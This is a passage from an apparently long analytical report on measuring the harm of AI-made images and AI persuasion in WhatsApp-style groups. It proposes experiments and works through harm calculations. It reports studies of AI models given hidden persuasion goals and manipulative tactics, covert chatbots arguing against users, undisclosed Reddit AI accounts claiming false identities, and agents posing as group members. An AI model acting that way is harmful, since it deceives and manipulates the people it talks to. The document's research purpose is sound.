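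The three-country experiment is more precise. Combining the two treatment arms and comparing them with the two control groups would give an interval of about ±0.08 standard deviations. That excludes large changes in the average participant's attitudes. But if political preference followed a bell curve centred on the point of indifference, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations would move about 3% of people from one side to the other, enough to decide a close election.

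Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. In the earlier hypothetical case of the doctor's cloned voice, one exposure in 500 led a parent to skip a vaccination, and each parent heard three voice notes. If 10% of parents would have skipped it anyway, the notes raise that to 10.6%. An experiment would need about 80,000 parents to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, even if it could block all the notes for half of them.

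Other experiments strengthen the case that short-term effects are small. Ventura and Tucker list experiments in which researchers changed what people saw on Facebook, or paid them to avoid news for two weeks, and also found no change in political attitudes. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, by Rathje, Asimovic and colleagues, is the plan for a much larger test, with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries. It will be more precise, but participants will reduce their social media use for only two weeks.

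All these studies are too short to measure effects that build up over years. Three weeks without media can't undo beliefs that a person formed before the experiment, and voters may be especially hard to move just before an election. Bowles, Croke and colleagues, in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, sent South Africans fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months and did find that recipients became better at judging information. This shows that repeated messages on the app can change judgment, but it doesn't establish that six months of false content would do equivalent damage, because fact-checks are not rumours.

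### When group members influence one another

Experiments that randomize individuals rest on the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is often false in a messaging group. If a woman in the treatment group stops watching videos, she also stops forwarding them to her brother. If he is in the control group, he sees fewer rumours too, so the difference between them understates the effect of the videos.

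This problem was probably small in Brazil, because a few hundred people recruited by advertisement across a huge country will seldom share a group. Another kind of spillover is harder to avoid, since the treated woman's brother can still watch the video and tell her about it at dinner. In *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, Daniels wrote for WhatsApp that over 90% of messages in the country were one-to-one and that most groups had about six people. The figures are old, but they suggest that content can still reach a person in many ways after she turns off media.

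An individual experiment therefore measures what happens when one person avoids the content and everyone around them still sees it. The harm estimate needs to know what would happen if nobody saw it. Suppose that direct exposure raises a person's belief by *d*, and that each person also moves by a fraction *s* of any change in the average belief of the group. Then

**effect of removing the content for everyone = d / (1 − s)**

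while treating a single member of a large group reveals only *d*. If *s* is 0.5, the true effect is twice the measured one. If members tend to argue against what others believe, *s* is negative and the individual experiment overstates the effect.

Spillovers can be as large as direct effects. Carney cites a study by Banerjee and colleagues (2020) of COVID-19 prevention messages sent to 25 million people in India. It found similar effects on recipients and on people in the same communities who had not received the messages, so comparing the two groups would have missed almost all of the effect.

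The remedy is to randomise whole groups, households or villages, which costs precision because people in the same group resemble one another. If each cluster has *m* participants and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the sample is worth less by a factor of

**1 + (m − 1)ρ**

With 20 people per group and a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same group, clustering increases the variance by a factor of 1.95, so 2,220 participants would provide about as much information as 1,140 independent ones. Researchers can also measure spillover directly by varying the share of each group that they treat, from none to most of it, and checking whether the untreated members change.

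### Isolating AI-made posts

None of these experiments estimates the effect of AI-made content. Suppose a participant would have received 1,000 images during the weeks without media. At the 1.1% prevalence estimated for groups in Uttar Pradesh in 2024, about 11 would have been AI-made, most of them harmless. Any effect of avoiding media would come almost entirely from the other 989 images and from the videos and voice notes. The treatment also did not remove AI-written text or conversations with AI agents.

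A better design would build on Carney's copied groups. Researchers could recruit adults who want to join a political group, tell them that software will filter the posts, and randomly assign them to one of three versions of the group. The first would contain every post. The second would replace AI-made posts with neutral pictures, to keep the volume equal. The third would replace them with ordinary posts making the same point, such as an edited photograph instead of a generated one. Comparing the first version with the second would measure the effect of the AI-made posts, while comparing it with the third would measure the effect of making them with AI rather than by ordinary means, which is closer to the counterfactual that the harm calculation requires.

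The small number of AI-made posts makes this difficult. The full groups in Tamil Nadu carried about 68 images a day, or 1,900 in four weeks. At 1.1%, 21 would be AI-made, and a member who looked at 28% of them would see six. Party officials posted fewer than four images a day, so a copy of their posts alone would contain about one AI-made image a month. Researchers would have to choose groups where AI-made posts are common, and the results would apply to groups like those. Detection errors would further reduce the difference between the versions, since a detector with a recall of 0.64 would leave over a third of the AI-made posts in the version that was supposed to have none.

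Copying everyone's posts would supply more material, but it would also pass on messages from members who had not consented. Carney avoided this by copying only the officials' posts, but this left out the conversation that seemed to make the groups influential. As a compromise, researchers could let the participants in each version talk among themselves, since all of them have consented. They would then have to randomise groups instead of individuals and recruit many more people.

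Ethics limits what the experiment can contain. Removing posts from some versions exposes nobody to extra falsehoods, except any they receive by joining a group they might not otherwise have found. Adding falsehoods is riskier because participants may forward them. Carney told participants which headlines were false as soon as they finished the quiz, but researchers cannot debrief a participant's aunt who has already received a forwarded voice note about vaccines. The third version should therefore replace only opinion, praise and ridicule, because researchers who rewrote a false medical claim without AI would still be spreading it.

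Researchers would also need to decide in advance what to do when a dangerous hoax appears in the unfiltered version. The defensible rule is to remove it from every version and warn the participants. That protects them but removes the most harmful posts from the experiment, which would then measure only the effect of the milder ones.

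## Testing AI persuasion under group-chat conditions

The field experiments on messaging apps did not isolate the effect of AI persuasion, but laboratory experiments can. In a typical one, paid participants rate a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI model for about ten minutes and rate the statement again. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

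Such experiments estimate the effect per exposure on people who have agreed to pay attention. They do not show how many people would ever have such a conversation, or whether the effect would be the same in a WhatsApp group.

### Manipulative replies and changed minds

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind extended this design to India and measured what people do as well as what they think. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

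Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In the explicit steering condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants could then act on their opinions, for instance by agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers had made up the charities, funds and supplements, and debriefed everyone at the end.

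Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative acts separately from their effects. Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Efficacy is how often people changed their beliefs or acted, compared with those who read the cards.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% in the other condition. Both versions changed more minds than the cards and persuaded more people to agree to sign a petition, but the two versions did not differ significantly on these outcomes, even though explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies. A count of manipulative phrases in donated messages may therefore be a poor measure of how many people those phrases influenced.

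The results also varied by subject. In the investment task, both versions of Gemini led more people to stake their bonus. In the health task, the version without explicit steering was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

Indian participants differed significantly from UK or US participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, which covered four outcomes in each of the three subjects. UK and US participants showed no significant difference in 9 of 14 comparisons. The 14 may be an error, since twelve outcomes should give only twelve comparisons between two countries.

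These tests pooled the experimental conditions, so they compare how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, not how much Gemini contributed. Suppose 20% of British participants sign a petition after reading cards and 30% after talking to Gemini, while the Indian figures are 40% and 50%. The countries would differ greatly, but Gemini would have added ten percentage points in both. Even so, the results are a good reason to check British or American estimates before applying them to India. The Indian participants came from crowd-working platforms, so they may also differ from villagers in Uttar Pradesh.

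### Why AI beat expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Their four experiments, whose first results appeared in June 2026, comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the three experiments on political attitudes, AI came out ahead of every kind of human persuader:

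| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points out of 100 | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are measured relative to a chat with an AI about something non-political. In the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

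AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

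The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the result can't establish that the number of claims caused the difference. The restricted AI is still a better guide to what an agent could do in a group chat. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words to each person (294 words per reply over 6.5 turns), and few members of a family group would read that much. The restricted AI's effect was still nearly ten points, but a well-prepared human could match it.

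Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the same political statements again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

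### Eight weeks of covert argument

In everyday use, people seldom ask a chatbot to argue against their own views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

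Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the covert effect would extend at most about 0.085 standard deviations either way. The true covert effect could therefore be zero, but is unlikely to be even half that of the open conversation.

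The comparison does not show whether the covert chatbot was less persuasive or had few chances to argue. If only one participant in ten mentioned the policy, the average effect on those people would be 0.34 standard deviations, almost the same as that of the open conversation. If everyone mentioned it, the effect on each person was tiny. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect would have had less time to fade, which may explain part of the difference.

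Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing for assistants that people open for their own purposes, but less so for an AI agent posing as a member of a political group, which can raise the topic itself every day.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's persuasiveness in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world. For closed groups, the lack of visible cases is only weak evidence that persuasion is absent, since few people outside the groups can see them.

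### A forward in place of a dialogue

Most AI-made content in closed groups so far seems to be posted or forwarded by people, and such items can't answer objections. It is uncertain how much this reduces their persuasive power. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) describes a large British study in which conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single messages, depending on the model, so a single message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that interacting with an AI was much more persuasive than reading one generic message. Single messages can change opinions. Hedrih's *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which written messages about public policies moved views by almost 10 points.

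Removing the dialogue might therefore reduce the effect by a third, or hardly at all. But participants in these studies received a written argument as part of a paid task, while a member of a busy WhatsApp group may glance at a picture for two seconds or stop a voice note halfway. The studies also compared texts, so they are little help in estimating the effect of a cloned voice.

### A known sender

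In a closed group, an AI-generated message usually appears under a person's name, but people can respond differently when they believe a machine is arguing with them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more.

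Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people reading political messages were more open to the opposing side's arguments, and more willing to share them, when they thought the source was AI.

If this holds in chat groups, the same words should persuade less when they appear to come from a person. But the supposed people in Tomaino's studies were strangers, whereas Pakistani adults told interviewers that they accept forwards from close friends and family without scrutiny. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that relationships can make messages unusually effective, and acknowledge that their persuaders were all strangers. A familiar name could therefore raise the effect of an AI-made message above the laboratory estimate, even if a stranger's name would lower it.

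### Replies, corrections and an audience

Laboratory participants usually decide alone, but members of a group can see one another's reactions and may worry about their reputation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that this difference matters. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, arguments for the conspiracy had little effect on what they wrote, while arguments against it had a large effect.

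One explanation is that people were reluctant to repeat a claim publicly even when they had come to find it more plausible. If members of real groups behave the same way, a false message could change beliefs without any visible sign in the chat, and few of the people it convinced would pass it on. A study that measured only replies and forwards would underestimate the message's effect on beliefs.

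Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the increase in belief. But those corrections came from the study, and members of a real group may supply far fewer. In the donated chats, members almost never corrected false items, and users in the Shorenstein Center's research found sharing corrections stressful.

Whether corrections work and whether they happen are separate questions. If members correct a share *c* of false items, a share *s* of the people who saw the item also see the correction, and the correction removes a share *r* of the effect, then what remains of the original effect is

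**1 − c × s × r**

Suppose corrections are completely effective (*r* = 1), but members correct only 5% of items (*c* = 0.05) and 60% of the people who saw an item see its correction. Corrections would then remove 3% of the total effect. If members corrected 50% of items, corrections would remove 30%. An experiment that shows everyone a correction estimates only *r*.

To estimate *r* for corrections by group members, researchers would have to randomise who receives one, because groups whose members correct one another may already be more sceptical. Who replies first also matters. A relative who writes "this is true, it happened to my neighbour" could strengthen a message's effect as much as a correction weakens it.

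### People who never chose to talk to a machine

People in persuasion experiments have agreed to take part, but voters can ignore a campaign's chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge a planned campaign contact on an issue they cared about. The researchers varied whether the contact came from a human or a chatbot, and whether it was meant to inform or persuade.

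In both countries, people judged contact by AI less acceptable, more threatening to their autonomy and less beneficial. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact from the campaign, and thought less of the organisation behind it. Their willingness to take part did not fall as consistently, though refusing to take part would limit exposure most directly. Respondents were also judging a description, and might react differently to receiving a friendly message in daily life.

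The penalty depends on people knowing that AI is involved. An agent that hides AI's involvement avoids the penalty, at least until somebody finds out. A member who forwards an AI-written text may not know that AI wrote it.

Knowing that a message is meant to persuade seems to weaken its effect more than knowing that AI wrote it. Hedrih reports that labelling messages as AI-generated did not change their effect, even though most participants believed the labels. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues. A label had only a small effect, but disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent lowered its estimated persuasiveness on every issue, by at least two points. Members of a closed group usually receive neither warning. In this respect, Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which did not tell people who their partner was, are closer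 to group chats than experiments with an openly declared chatbot.

### AI agents that join the group

If several members of a group are AI agents, they can also affect what seems normal there. Chen, Liu and colleagues studied this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), using a game of describing an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired players at random. Both described the same shape, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Over time, the group tended to settle on shared wording.

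The researchers varied the share of players that were AI agents. The last column below gives the average similarity of players' descriptions in the final round, where a higher score means closer agreement:

| Share of agents | Similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 0.534 |
| 50% | 0.594 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

A few agents helped the humans agree, apparently by adapting to human wording. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, humans and agents favored different wording. When agents were in the majority, agreement recovered, but largely around the agents' wording. Groups with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those dominated by agents used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Humans at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but gradually adopted it as it became the norm.

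This experiment tested shared conventions rather than political views. Few people care what a strange shape is called, and the similarity score encouraged players to agree, so they had less reason to resist than someone with a lifelong party loyalty. The results also depend on the model. Replacing it with a weaker one in the 33.3% condition raised the similarity score from 0.534 to 0.725. The results for the 12.5% condition are based on only three agents.

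The agents ran on the same model, so they started out with similar wording and looked like people who had independently reached the same view. This mechanism could plausibly carry over to chat groups. In a political group of 200, an operator would need about 67 accounts to make up a third of the members. But a few people usually write most of the messages, so a handful of active agents might produce a third of the conversation.

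### A better test

Researchers could test whether the laboratory results hold in closed groups by running an experiment in groups of people who already know one another. For each group, they would recruit one person to invite seven friends, relatives or colleagues to a new WhatsApp group, and every member would have to consent. A new group will be less lively at first than an existing one. But if researchers used existing groups, a single refusal would rule out the whole group, so the sample would consist mostly of groups whose members all trust researchers.

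The material should be real forwards from tiplines or donated messages. For each one, the researchers would prepare two versions with the same claim, length and format, one made with AI and one without. Several people should make the human versions so that the result does not depend on one talented designer. The researchers should set the same time limit for making each version. They would then send both versions through WhatsApp several times so that the files look like ordinary forwards.

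Each group would receive six items over six weeks. For each item, the researchers would randomly assign the group to the AI-made version, the human-made version or a neutral item in the same format. A member who has agreed to help would forward the assigned item, so it arrives from a known sender with the usual forwarding label. The researchers would compare the AI-made version with the neutral item to measure the message's whole effect, and with the human-made version to measure what AI adds.

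The study has to assign versions by group, because members will discuss what they see. Suppose the AI-made version shifts the beliefs of those who open it by 0.1 standard deviations more than the human-made one, 70% of members open each item, and the correlation between members of the same group is 0.05. The study would then need about 4,300 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 13,000 ratings across all three versions. If each person rated six items, that would take about 2,160 people in 270 groups, which is close to the size of the three-country WhatsApp experiment. The study would need more people if answers about different items were strongly related, and fewer if it asked participants about each topic before the experiment.

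In half the groups, a second helper could post a prepared correction whenever the item is false, to estimate the effect of corrections by group members. Another set of groups could receive five AI-made items on a topic instead of one. If every group received the same amount of material, the test could miss AI's main advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which was the quantity of information it supplied.

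Members would answer questions privately one day, one month and six months after each item. The six-month survey is essential because, in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the immediate effect was almost seven times the effect that remained after several months. The helpers' phones could also show who had opened each message, which would help distinguish items that didn't persuade members from items they hadn't opened.

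A long follow-up conflicts with debriefing, because researchers can't measure how long a false belief would have lasted once they correct it. They should therefore use only opinions and true claims for the six-month survey. False items should be low-stakes, like the AI-made picture of a supposed railway station in Ayodhya, and researchers should tell members the truth after the one-month survey. They should also ask members not to forward any items, but can't guarantee that nobody will.

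Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on Reddit without users' consent. They had undisclosed AI accounts argue with users of r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI-generated comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as being a trauma counsellor. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the Zurich researchers' paper was withdrawn from circulation. The comments show which tactics the AI accounts used in a real discussion, but not how many minds they changed compared with human replies.

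Members of the proposed groups would know that researchers supply some of the posts, that some may be misleading and that AI made some of them, but not which ones. This makes the test less realistic. If a warning about persuasive intent weakens persuasion here as it did with the British chatbot, the measured effects will be smaller than those in real groups. The comparison between AI-made and human-made versions should be less affected, because members receive the same warning about both.

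The design covers forwarded items better than it covers agents. An unknown account would stand out among eight friends, so researchers would have to test agents in larger groups of consenting strangers, such as people who want to join a party's discussion group.

### Can language models stand in for the group?

Simulating the members with language models would be much cheaper, and no real person would be misled. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 such simulations, which combined four models, five social networks of 18 to 42 agents and 55 policy statements. One or two agents tried to persuade the rest over ten rounds of posting, commenting and sharing. After each round, the software asked every other agent to choose one of seven answers, from disagreement to agreement, and calculated its position as

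**b = Σ pₖ (k − 1) / 6**

where *pₖ* is the probability that the model gave to answer *k*. A score of 0 is complete disagreement and 1 is complete agreement.

With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the sparser networks moved towards its position, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. With two persuaders on opposite sides, the first persuader instead did better in the densest network. Average positions also ended much closer to the opinion the underlying model gave when asked without social context. A simulated debate about vaccines might therefore reveal more about the model's leanings than about how a family would respond.

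The researchers studied AI agents and did not aim to reproduce human survey results. Their networks came from Twitter, where people see posts from the accounts they follow. In a WhatsApp group, every member receives every post, so the network is denser than any the researchers tested. Simulated people can also distort how the AI talking to them behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than in real ones.

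Simulations are still useful for preparing the group-chat test. Researchers could use them to check their software, find confusing questions, or see whether their analysis recovers an effect they have built in. Simulations can't reliably estimate the size of the effect on people until they have predicted real results correctly. Carney's experiment with party groups in Tamil Nadu would be a poor trial of this, because the models' training data may include accounts of it. A fairer trial would use the simulations to predict the results of the group-chat test before it starts, including which items people believe, which ones they correct and how much of the effect remains after six months.

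## Combining the evidence into an estimate of harm

The factors in a harm estimate have to come from different studies in different countries, and some are little better than guesses. Multiplying them is still useful because it shows which guesses affect the result most.

### Reaching people and changing their minds

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and can only then accept it. They compare campaign methods by what it costs to persuade one person:

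**cost per persuaded person = cost per exposure / effect per exposure**

Two survey experiments in the United States measured acceptance. In one, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay in-state college tuition, while others discussed the subject with a chatbot. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

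Participants had to watch the video, but real voters can ignore an advertisement. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. They used the lowest figure, 1%, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or 0.0005 as a proportion. Practitioners put the price of showing the advertisement 1,000 times at $50, or $0.05 per showing, so the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05/0.0005, or $100.

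An AI conversation also costs about 5 cents to run, but people have to be recruited to take part. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Including the running cost, that comes to $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter if each conversation has an effect of 5 percentage points. Offering people $1 to take part reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting through the survey platform Prolific reduced it to $48.

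The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues discounted the video ad's effect by 99% but did not discount the chatbot's, a difference they acknowledge. With the experts' median discount, the video ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same discount to the chatbot would raise its cost per persuaded voter from $74 to about $526. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their opinion on a policy, which may not change their vote.

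Willing listeners were also hard to find. Only 73 (0.9%) of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them.

These prices don't carry over to WhatsApp, where forwarding a picture is free and an agent already in a group needs no advertisement. The two steps still apply, though.

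### One estimate from start to finish

Chauchard and Garimella's count of AI-made images from 3,547 donors in Uttar Pradesh supplies most of the numbers for a rough estimate. No study has measured how such images affect Indian voters, so the last step uses the 0.0005 figure from the American advertisement.

| Step | Calculation | Result per person |
|---|---|---|
| Images received | 2,100,000 / 3,547 | 592 |
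| AI-made images | 592 × 1.1% | 6.5 |
| Partisan AI images | 6.5 × 3.1% | 0.2 |
| Chance of a changed view | 0.2 × 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

On these figures, partisan AI images changed the views of about 100 people per million. Of these images, 84% favoured the ruling BJP, so some of the changes would cancel out. If images for the other side are equally persuasive, the net movement towards the BJP is 84 minus 16, or 68 people per million.

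Nearly every step relies on an assumption that is probably wrong:

| Assumption | Reason for doubt | Estimate is probably |
|---|---|---|
| People see every image they receive | Members of Carney's party groups saw 28% of test pictures within two days | Too high |
| Donated groups are a person's only groups | Donors in the Indian pilot shared 2.5 of their 14.6 groups | Too low |
| Donors are typical | Most people approached at random in the pilot did not donate | Uncertain |
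| Only still images persuade | The count omits video, voice notes and text | Too low |
| Undetected AI images resemble detected ones | Photorealistic images are harder to detect and may be more political | Too low |
| The generators of spring 2024 are still typical | Newer ones are better and easier to use | Too low for 2026 |
| An Indian image works like an American video advertisement | The image is shorter, but a relative may have sent it | Uncertain |
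| Each image adds the same effect | Repetition may strengthen a message or bore people | Uncertain |
| Nothing would have replaced the AI images | People also make and share cheapfakes | Too high |

The 592 images may also cover different lengths of time for different donors, who could share past messages, future ones or both.

A changed view isn't necessarily a harm. For example, someone who prefers another party after seeing a flattering AI portrait of its leader has responded to ordinary campaigning. To estimate harm, an evaluator would have to count the misleading or hateful images separately from the rest and find out what people did after seeing them.

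### Which factor matters most

If AI images were 20 times as common, they would make up 22% of all images. Each person would receive 130 of them, including four partisan ones, and about one person in 500 would change their view. This assumes the partisan share stays at 3.1%. If the additional images were all greeting cards, the number of changed views would not rise.

The choice of discount affects the estimate more than the twentyfold rise in prevalence does. If the effect were 14% of that in the survey experiment, as the median expert guessed, about one person in 700 would change their view at the 2024 prevalence. At 60%, the highest guess, about one in 165 would. Across the guesses of all 12 experts, the estimate varies by a factor of 60.

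To compare all the factors, an evaluator can give each one a plausible range:

| Factor | Low | High | High / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images received per person | 592 | 3,460 | 5.8 |
| Share of images seen | 28% | 100% | 3.6 |
| AI share of images | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2 |
| Partisan share of AI images | 3.1% | 10% | 3.2 |
| Effect of seeing one | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 60 |

The high figure for images received is based on the assumption that people's other groups are as active as the donated ones. The 10% figure allows for the possibility that undetected images are more political than detected ones.

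Multiplying all the high values gives a result about 8,000 times as large as multiplying all the low ones. It is unlikely that every factor is at the same extreme, though. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical in ratio terms, the high/low ratios *r* combine into an overall ratio *R*:

**ln R = √[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + …]**

Here *R* is about 125. A perfect AI detector would reduce it only to about 119, whereas knowing the exact effect of one image would reduce it to about 13. An evaluator who can afford one more study of these images should therefore run an experiment in real groups rather than work on better detection. That advice would change if prevalence in 2026 turned out to be as uncertain as the effect.

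For AI agents, the number of people who reply to one replaces the number of images. These are the people per million who would change their view, using the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues measured and the same effect after the experts' median discount:

| Share of people who converse | Effect of 0.7 percentage points | Effect of 5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 50 |
| 0.9% (as with the $1 offer) | 63 | 450 |
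| 10% | 700 | 5,000 |

The estimate depends most on the share of people who converse, because that share varies a hundredfold in the table while the effect varies sevenfold. Nobody has measured that share in closed groups. An agent posing as a neighbour might get far more replies than an advertisement, or an administrator might remove the agent on the first day.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured average attitude shifts on a 100-point scale. These shifts can't be entered directly into this table, because ten people moving one point each is different from one person changing sides.

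### Subtracting the cheapfakes

All these figures are gross, with no counterfactual subtracted yet. For images, the correction is

**net effect = gross effect × (1 − s × q)**

where *s* is the share of AI images that somebody would have replaced with an ordinary one, and *q* is the influence of a typical replacement relative to the AI image. If people would have replaced 80% of the images with equally influential ones, AI accounts for 20 of the 100 changed views per million. If the replacements would have been 30% more influential, the net effect is −4 per million, meaning that AI slightly reduced the number of changed views.

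A *q* above 1 is possible. In Uttar Pradesh, AI images were less likely than others to get the "forwarded many times" label. Chauchard and Garimella found that AI-made hate speech relied on established themes such as "love jihad", a conspiracy theory that Muslim men seduce Hindu women to convert them. The few misleading images mostly showed things like idealised infrastructure or false health claims.

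Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (2024) makes a similar argument about violent campaign rhetoric that endangered Muslims. Generative AI helped spread some of it, but the article attributes the harm to the rhetoric and not necessarily to the tools. This argument is persuasive when somebody would have published the same message without AI. It is weaker if AI let them publish the message in ten languages or in many more versions, because the tool would then have exposed more people to it.

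Using Chauchard and Garimella's labels for whether an image needed AI would probably make *s* too high, because people would not have made every image they could have made with a photo editor.

AI agents that hold conversations are harder to replace. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary human persuaders £12 an hour, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a conversation cost about £2.80 in wages. At that rate, talking to 20,000 parents would cost £56,000, while AI would cost about $1,000 at 5 cents a conversation. Wages are lower in India, but the gap would still be large.

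If a party already has thousands of volunteers, however, AI may replace conversations that would have taken place anyway. The estimate should then include only the difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the volunteers. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders.

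### When sources disagree

When sources disagree, it is usually better to use each one only for the factor it can measure than to average them. Tiplines are good for finding items, donated messages for counting how many arrive, surveys for asking who remembers them, and experiments for measuring effects. Averaging the 1.1% for donated images and the 20.5% for BOOM's fact-checks, for instance, would give a figure that describes neither. Capture-recapture doesn't avoid this problem, because the same popular items tend to enter every collection.

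When a source covers only part of the population, an evaluator can calculate the overall figure under different assumptions about the rest. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021), an earlier paper on the Checkpoint data, cites a survey in which more than one in six Indian WhatsApp users belonged to a public group set up by a political party. *Images and misinformation in political groups* found that about 13% of image shares in public political groups were misinformation. If all users receive the same number of images, the overall share of images that are misinformation is 2.2% if the other five sixths of users receive none, and 13% if they receive as much as members of the public groups.

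Other sources can narrow these bounds, but only with further assumptions. Coders judged 2.2% of images false in the party workers' closed groups, or 5.1% if a single coder's judgment was enough. If those figures applied to everyone outside the public groups, the overall share would be between 4.0% and 6.4%. The share of false images may be higher or lower in family groups than in party workers' groups, so an evaluator should report the wider bounds too.

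Estimates can also be checked against experiments on the whole app. Suppose a person sees 150 images in four weeks and a tenth of them are partisan. If each of those 15 images changed the views of 3% of the people who saw it, the highest value in the table of ranges, together they could change the views of up to 45% of people. The results of the three-country WhatsApp experiment suggest that total shifts of more than about 3% are unlikely, which limits the effect to about 0.2 percentage points per image. The median expert's guess of 0.7 points is also above that limit.

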